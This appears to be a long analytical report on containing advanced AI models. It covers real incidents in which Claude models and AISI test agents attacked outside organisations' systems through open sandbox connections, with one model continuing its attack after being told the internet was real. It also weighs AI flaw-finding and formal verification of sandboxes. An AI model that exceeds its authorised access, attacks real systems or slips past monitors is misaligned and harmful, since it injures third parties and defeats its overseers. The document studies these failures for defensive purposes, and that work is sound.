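OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The models had not escaped containment, because the test environments were already connected to the internet. This was due to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside partner that had built the environments. Anthropic had told the models in its instructions that they had no internet access.

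The earliest of these incidents dated from April, but Anthropic found them only after it started looking, on 23 and 24 July. It managed to reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which had the same cause and which the first search had missed. A much wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

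In July, Anthropic said the models had used the open connection because they believed the real systems were part of a simulation. It later withdrew that claim, partly because of follow-up experiments with one of the models, Claude Mythos 5. The model continued its attack even when researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic still held that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended.

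Open connections seem to be a common mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company also found various configuration errors in its own sandboxes, and that models had used them, though without compromising anything outside. The company admits that in the July cases it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

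The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave agents internet access during testing. Its *Incident Report* explains that the access was meant to let them download tools and show what they could do. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. The sandbox protecting AISI's own systems did not fail, and no agent tried to break out of it.

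AISI's staff reacted much faster than OpenAI's, stopping every run within an hour of an alert on 28 July. But the agents had been misbehaving since 25 July. Nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself, so the problem went unnoticed until general security monitoring raised the alert. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and says it did not reconsider soon enough as models improved.

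### What better code would change

These accounts cover six incidents. The agents got out because of unknown flaws in one, misconfiguration in four, and a deliberate choice in one. These counts are weak evidence of how common each cause is, since all four misconfigurations were in environments from the same partner. But the incidents do show that an agent can do serious harm without defeating any security software.

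A builder model could help most by finding unknown flaws before the contained model does. It might also make a simpler design practical. After the incident, OpenAI removed Artifactory from this research environment, and it now wants several independent controls at each point, so that an agent would have to defeat all of them. Such controls take a lot of work to build and maintain, and cheap AI labour could do much of it.

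A perfectly written sandbox can still be misconfigured, so someone has to check the environment as it runs. Anthropic now asks its partners to do this before every test. It also asks them to have the model under test look for ways out, under close supervision and without internet access. That model is the strongest one available for the check, but a model trying to escape could leave out what it found. A trusted builder model would be weaker but more likely to report its findings honestly, so a company has reason to use both.

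Somebody also has to decide which systems the builder should examine. Anthropic had been using its models to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes since it developed Claude Mythos Preview, months before the July disclosures. Anthropic says this work missed evaluations, especially those that outside partners ran. More skilful models would not have helped there, because nobody had asked them to check those environments.

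AI could speed up patching by testing each update and preparing it for installation. The company would still have to accept the interruptions, and it would remain exposed from the time a flaw is announced until a fix arrives.

A builder model would have made little difference to AISI's decision to allow internet access, or to the advice at OpenAI on 27 June that the test could continue. AI can help staff investigate alerts, but this help has limits. When Anthropic tried its new monitors on records of the incidents, the monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. The monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour.

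OpenAI has since changed its rules for responding to alarms. If staff receive one of the most serious alerts and cannot confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. A builder model could draft a rule like this, but managers have to adopt it, and the people on call have to be willing to stop an expensive test when they are not sure anything is wrong.

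## How well do AI systems find security flaws, and does that favour the defender?

A builder model can help engineers fix only the flaws it finds. AI systems now find thousands of security flaws, including some in the software that companies use for sandboxes, and the published results are mostly counts of the flaws found. But containment depends on how many flaws remain, which nobody knows outside staged contests.

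### A contest with planted flaws

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition for AI systems that find and repair flaws without human help. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of real open-source code in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), taking 45 minutes on average to submit a repair. Systems in the semifinal a year earlier found 37% and repaired 25%. These scores combine the results of several teams' systems, so a company using only one should expect it to find and repair fewer flaws.

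The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and repaired 11 of them. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that all 11 repairs were to Java programs. The systems repaired none of the six real flaws in C programs. Six cases are too few to prove much, but C matters most for containment because most operating system kernels are written in it.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. A "task" was any scoring success, such as demonstrating or repairing a flaw, and several teams could score for the same flaw. The teams spent $359,000 on computing and language models, or about $5,000 for each distinct flaw they found, which is within the range that companies pay outside researchers for a single report. DARPA then offered the finalists prizes for searching important open-source software, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that they had found 83 more flaws by March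 2026.

The contest is unusual because the organisers knew how many planted flaws there were. All seven systems missed nine of them. Nobody knew how many real flaws the code contained, so the 18 the systems found could have been most of them or very few.

### Three models search Firefox

The web browser Firefox offers a rough preview of the chain of handoffs, because engineers have searched it with a series of stronger models.

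In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 searched Firefox for two weeks and produced 112 reports. Of these, 22 described security flaws (Axios, *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI*, 2026). Mozilla, which develops Firefox, rated 14 of the flaws as high severity. That was almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025 (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, 2026).

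Mozilla then searched Firefox with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws found in that search. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) rates 180 of them as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April altogether, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

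In November, OpenAI announced that a third model, GPT-6 Cyber, had found 81 more Firefox vulnerabilities. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI also suggested fixes.

Suppose Opus 4.6 had been the builder and Mythos Preview the model it had to contain. Opus would have found 22 flaws and left at least 271 for Mythos Preview to find. Most of those 271 were probably already there when Opus searched, since the flaws Mozilla has described publicly include some that are 15 and 20 years old. On these figures, Opus found less than a tenth of the two searches' combined total.

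This comparison is somewhat unfair to Opus, because Mozilla had built much better search tools by the time it used Mythos Preview, and Opus found further flaws when Mozilla ran it with those tools. A fair test would have given both models the same tools and the same amount of computing. Still, an engineer who concluded when the first search ended that Firefox had few flaws left would have been badly wrong.

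The drop from 271 flaws to 81 might mean that Firefox is running out of them, but the two searches may have differed in effort, and Firefox had gained new code in between. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, has argued that its defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all", according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. Mozilla had also seen no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found. However, Mozilla said in May that it had not found every flaw, and an August security advisory from Mozilla (2026) credits outside reporters with more high-impact flaws, including one that allowed an escape from a browser sandbox.

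### From a report to a repair

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave about 50 organisations early access to Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. In the first month, they and Anthropic found more than 10,000 of high or critical severity, according to *Project Glasswing* (2026). One partner, the internet company Cloudflare, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

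Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and keeps a public record of the results. The May figures below are from a post at Openwall (2026), a site that hosts security mailing lists, and the November figures are from Anthropic's (2026) dashboard.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
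| Reported flaws with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws with a patch rose from 6% to 12%, while the number without one tripled. Anthropic may not know of every patch, and the totals have also changed for other reasons. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that some totals fell from October to November because many reports had turned out to be duplicates.

False alarms seem manageable. By November, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. The firms judged 94.2% to be real, although that figure includes flaws already reported by others and flaws that maintainers may never fix. The models were less reliable at judging severity. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real, but rated only 62.4% high or critical themselves.

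Some of the flaws listed on the dashboard are in software that companies use for containment, including the Linux kernel, runc (which starts containers) and Firecracker (which runs lightweight virtual machines). A builder model that searched for flaws in such components would clearly be useful.

None of these counts measures how secure the software is now. A rising count could mean that a program is getting worse or that people are searching it harder. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, warn against using counts of published flaws to measure security, because companies need not publish flaws they find themselves. Mozilla used to group many internally found flaws under one entry and now lists each separately, so its count would rise even if it found no more flaws than before. The research group Epoch AI notes that published figures also leave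 out flaws that somebody has found but not yet disclosed.

### What Britain's AI Security Institute measured

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* measures how well models attack, using short exercises in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level exercises, but Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. AISI also asked Mythos Preview to take full control of a simulated company network, which requires 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts.

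A newer version of the same model succeeded in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than that trend predicted. A builder only a few months older than the model it must contain may therefore be far weaker at hacking.

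Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated what Mythos Preview could do. They pointed out that GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of tests, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). That may be a fair criticism of the publicity, but it means at least two companies had to contain a model this capable.

AISI's simulated networks were easier targets than a well-run company's. Nobody was defending them, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The models also began with access to the network. A contained model starts in a similar position because it already has an account and some tools, but a sensible company would be monitoring it.

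AISI has also used models for defence, in an exercise similar to a builder's job. Over two weeks in 2026, its staff had several models look for weaknesses in a test copy of the platform its researchers use. The agents had an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports that the agents found several real problems, including a five-step route to other users' data that routine review would probably have missed. A single model found that route for less than £150, and model use for the whole project cost less than £1,000.

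When a model only read the source code, it produced the most warnings of serious flaws, but many were exaggerated or described risks that other parts of the system already prevented. This method was the easiest to set up but took the most human time, because AISI's most experienced engineers had to sort through the warnings. Agents that tested their ideas on the running system gave more conclusive results. One basic alarm system detected none of the autonomous agent's activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of it.

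### The flaws that remain

Containment needs much more than a good search for flaws, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and the builder has a 95% chance of finding and fixing each one. The builder's successor then has a 50% chance of finding each flaw that remains.

A flaw can let the successor out only if the builder misses it and the successor finds it, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.025. The probability that none of the 100 flaws lets it out is (1 − 0.025)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.08. The successor therefore finds at least one flaw the builder missed about 92% of the time, even though the builder removes 95 of the 100 on average.

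If the builder finds each flaw with 99.9% probability, the successor's chance falls to about 5%. Starting with fewer flaws also lowers that chance.

| Flaws at the start | Builder's chance of finding each | Average number left | Chance that the successor finds at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 5 | 92% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 0.1 | 5% |
| 10 | 95% | 0.5 | 22% |
| 2 | 95% | 0.1 | 5% |

The example assumes that finding one flaw makes neither model more or less likely to find another, and that the successor's chance of finding a flaw does not depend on whether the builder missed it. Real searches are unlikely to fit these assumptions. The flaws that the builder misses are probably the harder ones, and if the two models tend to miss the same flaws, the successor will find fewer of the remaining flaws than in the example. But the successor might also recognise a class of flaws that the builder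 could not, and then find many at once.

The calculation also counts every flaw as a way to escape. Mozilla points out that one serious flaw is usually not enough to take over Firefox, because an attacker has to get through several layers. Layers help most when each one already has few flaws. A model facing two independent layers, each with a 92% chance of failing, would still escape about 85% of the time, compared with about 0.25% if each layer had a 5% chance of failing.

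No company can work out its own odds this way, because it knows how many flaws its builder found but not how many its system had to begin with. If the builder finds 95 flaws in one system and none in another, the second may have fewer flaws, or it may have kinds of flaws that the builder cannot recognise.

### Which side has the stronger model

Much of the encouraging evidence for defenders comes from cases where they had the best model. The partners in Project Glasswing could use Mythos Preview while almost everyone else had weaker models, and they could read and change all their own source code. At the launch, Anthropic argued that the same skills make such models both dangerous to software and valuable for repairing it, and hoped to give defenders a lasting advantage.

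The head start is short. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, a slightly stronger model, about two months after it announced Mythos Preview. In 2025, AISI found that models anyone can download and run were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models in hacking ability. The gap has since narrowed, but AISI does not know whether these models will match the leading models' latest jump.

In the chain of handoffs, the defender has the weaker model and the attacker has the stronger one, so the experience of Glasswing's partners is less relevant to the plan than it seems. The move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview in Firefox is a closer comparison, and there Mythos Preview found many flaws that Opus 4.6 had missed.

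A company building containment has one advantage over Mozilla and Cloudflare. Those two already face attackers, while model N+1 cannot attack anything until the company starts it. The engineers could keep it switched off until they had fixed every flaw they knew about and searched the system again. Waiting costs money, though, and a company racing competitors may not wait long.

The defender also has a disadvantage in containment, because a model trying to escape has only its own container to attack. Ordinary security can succeed by making an attack difficult enough that criminals move on to an easier victim. Making a container harder to break than most other systems may therefore not be enough.

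### Patches take time and sometimes break things

Finding flaws used to be the slow part of security work, but Anthropic now considers the bottleneck to be checking, reporting and repairing them. In May, it said maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a high- or critical-severity flaw found by Mythos Preview. Some maintainers asked the company to send its reports more slowly.

More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort. The Firefox team now spends 27% of its engineering effort on fixing security flaws, up from about 10% a year earlier, according to *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026). Ajit Varma, the head of Firefox, is fairly optimistic that this will let engineers fix flaws before criminals exploit them. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to *Surge in software patches likely behind recent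 tech outages, experts say* (The Straits Times, 2026).

A rushed patch can do damage of its own, because it may change a part of the system on which everything else depends. On 17 November, an internal network that the US National Security Agency uses for classified information went down during what the agency said was routine maintenance. In October, AI had helped to uncover flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that the patching that followed had caused some systems to "not come back up", and that this was what had happened at the agency (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, Associated Press).

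The evidence for the other outages that month is weaker. Microsoft traced its outage to a defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer. It said that AI had not caused the outage, but did not say whether the fix concerned security. Forlini (2026), in *A failure of implementation*, also reports that some patches for flaws found by AI caused system failures. These cases give administrators a reason to test patches before installing them, which leaves the flaws unpatched for longer.

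Attackers can also study a published patch to find the flaw it fixes, which puts unpatched machines in more danger. Grantham-Philips and colleagues write that Google has reported criminals using language models to do this. They also spoke to Justin Cappos, a security researcher at New York University, who said that AI is not yet as good at repairing flaws as at exploiting them. The 2025 contest does not test that directly, but the teams there found more flaws than they repaired.

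A flaw is easiest to deal with before anyone relies on the code. In 2024, Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches for flaws, found one in the database program SQLite before the faulty code reached an official release. The developers fixed it the same day, and users did not need to install an update. A builder model that checks new containment code before the company uses it would have the same advantage. Mozilla also plans to have models check each change to Firefox as engineers add it.

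A company can also patch faster if it owns the code. Anthropic sells a tool that customers use to find and fix flaws in their own software, and they patched more than 2,100 flaws with it in its first three weeks. Volunteers often maintain open-source software, and a company that relies on it has to wait for them or write its own fix.

### Why a small system is easier to clear

A general-purpose operating system has to run almost any program on many kinds of machines, so it contains a lot of code that a particular sandbox never needs, and any of that code may have flaws. It also keeps changing, and new features and patches may introduce flaws even as engineers remove old ones, so they never finish looking for them.

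A purpose-built container can do much less. It might only start a program, give it a few files, limit its memory and return its output, and the engineers can stop adding features. A person can read all of its code, several models can search it repeatedly for flaws, and the company can repeat the search whenever a better model becomes available. In the earlier example, cutting the number of flaws from 100 to two reduced the successor's chance of finding one as much as raising the share of flaws the builder finds from 95% to 99.9%.

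A design change can also remove many possible flaws at once. In recent years, researchers had found several ways to escape one of Firefox's sandboxes, all of which relied on the same weakness. Mozilla changed the design to block every escape of this type. When its engineers later read the records of the AI searches, they saw that the models had tried many times to escape this way and failed. A builder that proposed such design changes could accomplish more than one that reported individual flaws.

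Small components can still have serious security flaws. Amazon designed Firecracker to be much smaller than ordinary virtual machine software, but Anthropic's models found a high-severity flaw in it. They also found a critical flaw in wolfSSL, a well-regarded security library that runs on billions of devices. Anthropic's own network filter was also a small component, and it failed because its designers had misunderstood what it permitted.

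A small container leaves the company with little code to search only if everything else in the trusted computing base is also small. If the container depends on an ordinary Linux kernel, the company still has to search millions of lines.

Repeated searches that find no flaws are better evidence of security for a small, unchanging system than for a large one, because each search can cover the whole of the small system. They suggest that another model of similar ability would probably find nothing either. They are weaker evidence about what model N+1 would find, because its ability to find flaws that earlier models missed is one reason the company needs to contain it.

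## Can AI-written proofs make containment secure against any attacker?

Unlike a search for flaws, formal verification can show that a program obeys a rule on every possible input, including inputs nobody has thought to try. Engineers have known how to do this for decades, but the proofs took too much expert labour for most projects. In 2026, AI models began to write such proofs for widely used software.

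### A gate with a list of addresses

Suppose a contained model may send messages only to approved addresses, and a small program, the gate, controls its only connection to the network. Engineers could test the gate with a million messages and still miss one that it wrongly lets through. To verify the gate formally, they need a specification, an implementation, a proof and a proof checker.

The specification is a precise rule. Here it could be that every message the gate has ever released has an address on the list.

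The implementation is the program. When a message arrives, the gate checks whether its address is on the list. If it is, the gate releases the message. Otherwise, the gate deletes the message.

The proof again uses induction, this time over messages in the order they arrive rather than over models. Before the first message arrives, the gate has released nothing, so it has not broken the rule. Now suppose it has not broken the rule so far and another message arrives. If the address is on the list, the rule allows the gate to release the message. If it is not, the gate releases nothing new. The program can do nothing else, so it never breaks the rule, however many messages arrive and whatever they contain.

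The proof checker is a separate program that reads the proof and accepts it only if every step follows.

The proof holds no matter who writes the messages, so it covers a brilliant attacker as well as a careless user. Attempting a proof can also expose flaws. If the program compared only the first 20 characters of each address, it would probably pass ordinary tests, but the proof would fail because matching 20 characters does not establish that the whole address is on the list.

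A gate that deletes every message also meets this specification, so engineers who want a useful gate have to add a second rule requiring it to release every message whose address is on the list.

### Accepting a proof from an untrusted author

Real proofs have far more steps than the one above. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In principle people could do this by hand, but there are so many steps that they leave it to computers.

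Checking a proof is much easier than writing one. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025), a physicist at MIT, compares writing verified code to finding a needle in a haystack, and checking it to confirming that something is a needle. Tegmark says that a proof checker needs only about 300 lines of Python, which is short enough for people to read closely. They can then use it on any proof, whether it comes from a colleague, a weak model or a hostile one, because the checker rejects proofs with errors, accidental or deliberate.

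Checkers can have bugs too. Lean, a language in which people and AI models write proofs for a computer to check, relies on a small trusted component called its kernel (unrelated to an operating system's kernel). In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that for years people found very few serious bugs in it. Then AI models became good at finding bugs, and in 2026 there was a short burst of discoveries in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some people began to worry that an AI might exploit such a bug to avoid writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen an AI try this without being asked to.

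Lean users could already guard against a faulty checker by running the same proof through several checkers written by different programmers, in the hope that the checkers would not share a bug. Breitner added another defence by writing a checker, con-leche, and a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. That formal proof assumes standard set theory, as most of mathematics does.

Proof files can themselves be dangerous because they are computer code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, describes putting 13 million lines of AI-written proof into a sandbox before compiling them, since unknown code could in theory delete files. A company that lets an AI model write proofs about its containment should therefore already have some containment in which to check them.

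Someone still has to read the specification. Xena gives a two-line statement in Lean that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number. Nobody could prove it, so people would soon notice the mistake. A specification that is too weak is more dangerous because it makes the proof easier, so the mistake could go unnoticed.

### Twenty years of labour for one kernel

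The first operating system kernel to be directly verified was Kit, which had about 300 lines of machine language. The best-known verified kernel, seL4, came out in 2009. It is a microkernel, so it does only the most basic jobs and leaves the rest to ordinary programs. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) puts seL4 at about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly.

The seL4 team first wrote an abstract specification of what each kernel operation should do, then a more detailed version that a computer could run, and finally the C code. They proved that each version behaves only in ways that the previous one allows. This relationship, called refinement, lets engineers reason about the simple specification and apply many of their conclusions to the C code.

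The refinement proofs are about 165,000 lines long, or 19 lines for every line of C, according to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026). Libraries and other supporting material bring the total to about 200,000.

Estimates of the labour vary with what they include. The survey gives about 22 person-years for the whole verification, while *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites 20 for the proofs. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025) gives only 12 person-years, or $350 per line of code, probably because it leaves out tools that later projects could reuse. Even at that price, the kernel cost about $3 million.

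The original proof showed that the C code does what the specification requires. Later proofs extended this to the compiled program that the processor runs, and showed that the kernel controls access and the flow of information between programs (*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026)). Engineers have to repeat some of this work for each type of processor. In August 2026, Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on seL4's proofs, completed the last of the main security proofs for 64-bit ARM processors (AArch64). If a published list of assumptions holds, a program running on seL4 on these processors cannot interfere with another program or learn its information without authorisation, which is close to what a sandbox has to guarantee.

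Changing the kernel also took a lot of work. When the team added one feature, verifying the kernel again took around a person-year. Few companies would accept a year's delay for a fix like the one Anthropic made to Cowork.

Size matters even more for proofs than for flaw-hunting. A study of seL4 and other large projects found that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves. If a system is twice as big, its proof is about four times as long. If engineers can divide a system into ten equal parts and verify each separately, the total effort falls to about a tenth, because each part needs about a hundredth of the original effort. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* uses this to argue for building an operating system from small modules with simple interfaces, with seL4 isolating the modules from each other.

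### How much of the labour AI can do

"Vericoding" means giving an AI model a formal specification and having it write both the program and the proof. In his talk, Tegmark reports success rates of 82%, 44% and 27% in three programming languages. The figures come from *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote. The study counts a task as solved if any of nine models solved it, so a company using one model should expect lower success rates.

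| Language | At least one of nine models | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 68% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Rust, with the Verus verifier | 44% | 31% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 27% | 18% (GPT-5) |

On most tasks, the models had five attempts, and they saw the checker's error messages after each failure. Dafny automates much of the proving, which partly explains its higher score. Most tasks needed fewer than 100 lines of code.

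The researchers inspected a sample of the successful solutions by hand and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from a different language. They had also written checks for cheating, such as switching off the proof checker or replacing the requirement with one that is always true, and these caught some cases.

Tegmark also reports that success on an easier task, proving that existing code meets its specification, rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. The 96% is again the combined score of several models, while the 68% is one model's score. The best single model reached 89%, still a large improvement.

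These models are now old, and progress since then is easiest to see in proofs for existing verified projects. In an earlier test, GPT-4 proved 27% of a selection of seL4's theorems. Zhang and colleagues trained a much smaller model on other seL4 proofs, and it proved 52% of a larger selection. In March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* gave an example of two reasoning models that understood the context of an seL4 theorem but misused one of the project's standard proof commands.

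By July, an agent in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan and Kan, 2026) had proved every theorem it was given, without help from an expert. These included all 318 theorems in one library, where earlier AI provers had proved barely one in eight. The agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7, chose its own approach. The software around it accepted a proof only if the proof checker did, and made sure the agent had not dropped anything it was supposed to prove. Tests like these use theorems that people have already stated, so the model does not have to decide what to prove.

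Two projects in the autumn dealt with software that was not written with proofs in mind. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with Theorem, a formal methods company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026).

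OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the specifications came from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. The researchers automatically converted these tests into statements about every input of up to 64 megabytes, and Claude proved that none of those inputs causes a crash. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed. Because the proofs are about compiled code, users do not have to trust the compiler.

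Claude wrote 900 times as many lines of proof as the whole seL4 development contains. The comparison makes the achievement look bigger than it is, because AI-written proofs can be very long-winded and the absence of crashes is a much simpler property than the full behaviour of a kernel. But nobody had to write a specification for each library by hand, so the method is easier to repeat on other software.

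The other project was harder. In *AlphaProof Code*, a paper from Google DeepMind, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of the software that encrypts messages in the Signal app. One property is that an attacker who steals today's keys cannot use them to read earlier messages. The proofs apply to the machine code of the real, unmodified software. People guided an AI agent in writing the specifications and approved the result, and then other agents worked on the proofs by themselves. They produced about 6.5 million lines of proof that nobody needs to read, but the proofs rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to read and trust, including a description of how the processor behaves.

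### A proof that nobody had read

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 175,187 files with about 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean community certified that it was correct the next day, though nobody could have read it by then.

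The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how people could be sure the proof was correct. Dozens of people compiled the files and got the same result. Several independent checkers accepted the proof, including con-leche and another checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness. The checkers worked from an exported copy that contained no runnable code, so malicious instructions in the original files could not have affected them. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that con-leche checked the 61.6-gigabyte export in just over three minutes on a large computer.

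On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a rewritten version of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the original. Six checkers accepted it. Rubinstein has used AI models to write a guide to the original proof for human readers. The guide's second version is 265 pages long and still takes a central step from the Lean files without proving it. Mathematicians could be certain of the result well before they understood why it was true, and engineers could likewise rely on a proof about a sandbox before they understood it.

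They would still have to understand the statement, and the Riemann hypothesis was an unusually easy case. Its statement takes only a couple of lines in Lean, using definitions from a library that experts have checked carefully. People had written it before the proof existed, as *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reports, so the AI could not choose a convenient version. Two separate tools then confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

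Other statements take much more reading. Xena mentions a statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, that depends on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. It also warns that a proof released with a paper may not prove the paper's main result, which was true of about 38 of the 290 AI-written papers that OpenAI released with Lean code in October. Containment will probably resemble these cases more than the Riemann hypothesis, because each system needs its own specification and people haven't had a century and a half to agree on it.

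### Treating the model as able to do anything

Moon and Varshney's proof about PocketFlow, the software between an agent and the outside world, covers every action the agent can request. It treats the AI as an empty procedure that may return any of those actions, a technique called "havoc". The verifier then has to show that the software stays within its policy whichever action the procedure returns each time.

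PocketFlow has only about 100 lines of code, and the verified version recognises four types of action. Its policy lets the agent read files only inside a chosen folder, use approved tools, and take a limited number of steps. Moon and Varshney believe this is the first such proof for an agent framework.

The argument uses refinement, as seL4's does. It compares a simple abstract model of the software with a detailed one that describes how the software operates. At each step, the software is in some state, the AI chooses an action, and the software produces an event, such as reading a file or refusing to, and moves to a new state. The detailed model refines the abstract one if three conditions hold:

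1. The two models start in matching states.
2. Whenever the detailed model takes a step from a matching state, the abstract model can take a step with the same action that produces a matching event and leads to a matching state.
3. If the abstract step obeys the abstract policy, the matching detailed step obeys the detailed policy.

By the theorem, if the abstract model obeys its policy for every possible sequence of actions, and the detailed model refines the abstract one, then the detailed model also obeys its own policy for every possible sequence.

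The proof starts with an arbitrary sequence of actions that an AI might choose. Both models start in matching states. By the second condition, each step of the detailed model has a matching step in the abstract model with the same action, so the whole detailed run has a matching abstract run. The abstract model is safe for every sequence of actions, so each step of the abstract run obeys the policy. By the third condition, each detailed step does too. Because the argument applies to any sequence of actions, it holds however clever the AI's strategy is.

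Dafny checks this argument and then translates the verified program into Python, the language PocketFlow runs in. Moon and Varshney also tested the Python version with both permitted and forbidden actions, and it carried out only the permitted ones.

### Having a model write the specification

Moon and Varshney automated most of the work in a seven-stage process. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the code, and Claude Opus 4.7 did most of the reasoning. The process wrote the specification and the proof, ran the checks, and repaired the proof when something failed.

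A model with access to a program's code might write a specification that describes what the program already does. The program would be certain to meet that specification, so the proof would be worthless. To prevent this, the stage that writes the safety property receives only a description of the interface and a template. Later stages can read the code but cannot weaken the property.

Each specification must also pass three tests before the final proof attempt. First, it must be valid Dafny. Second, the proof must fail when the process removes nearly everything that makes it work, because a specification that an empty proof can satisfy imposes no requirements. Third, the proof must also fail when a model inserts a plausible mistake.

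Moon and Varshney ran the process on two small agents, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents. For each agent, they compared the normal process with a version in which the model could see the code while writing the property. Every specification passed all three tests, and Dafny accepted every proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each.

One of those proofs was partly vacuous. The template had a list for the tools an agent uses but nothing for the documents it retrieves. The model without access to the code listed each document as a tool, so the rule requiring approval for everything on the list still covered the documents. The model with access to the code identified the mismatch and left the list empty. The rule was then true only because the list was empty, and the proof placed no limit on which documents the agent could retrieve.

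Moon and Varshney report this problem themselves and propose an extra check for it. It occurred in a tiny program, with a model that had no apparent reason to cheat. If a company let its builder model write specifications for a large system, the same problem would probably occur and be harder to spot, so people should write the specifications or read them very carefully.

### What people still have to trust

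Anyone relying on the PocketFlow proof has to trust several things:

- the policy, which has to forbid everything that the users want forbidden
- the mappings between the abstract model and the detailed one
- the assumption that the agent can affect the outside world only through the verified software
- the small piece of code that turns the model's output into one of the recognised actions
- Dafny's verifier and compiler.

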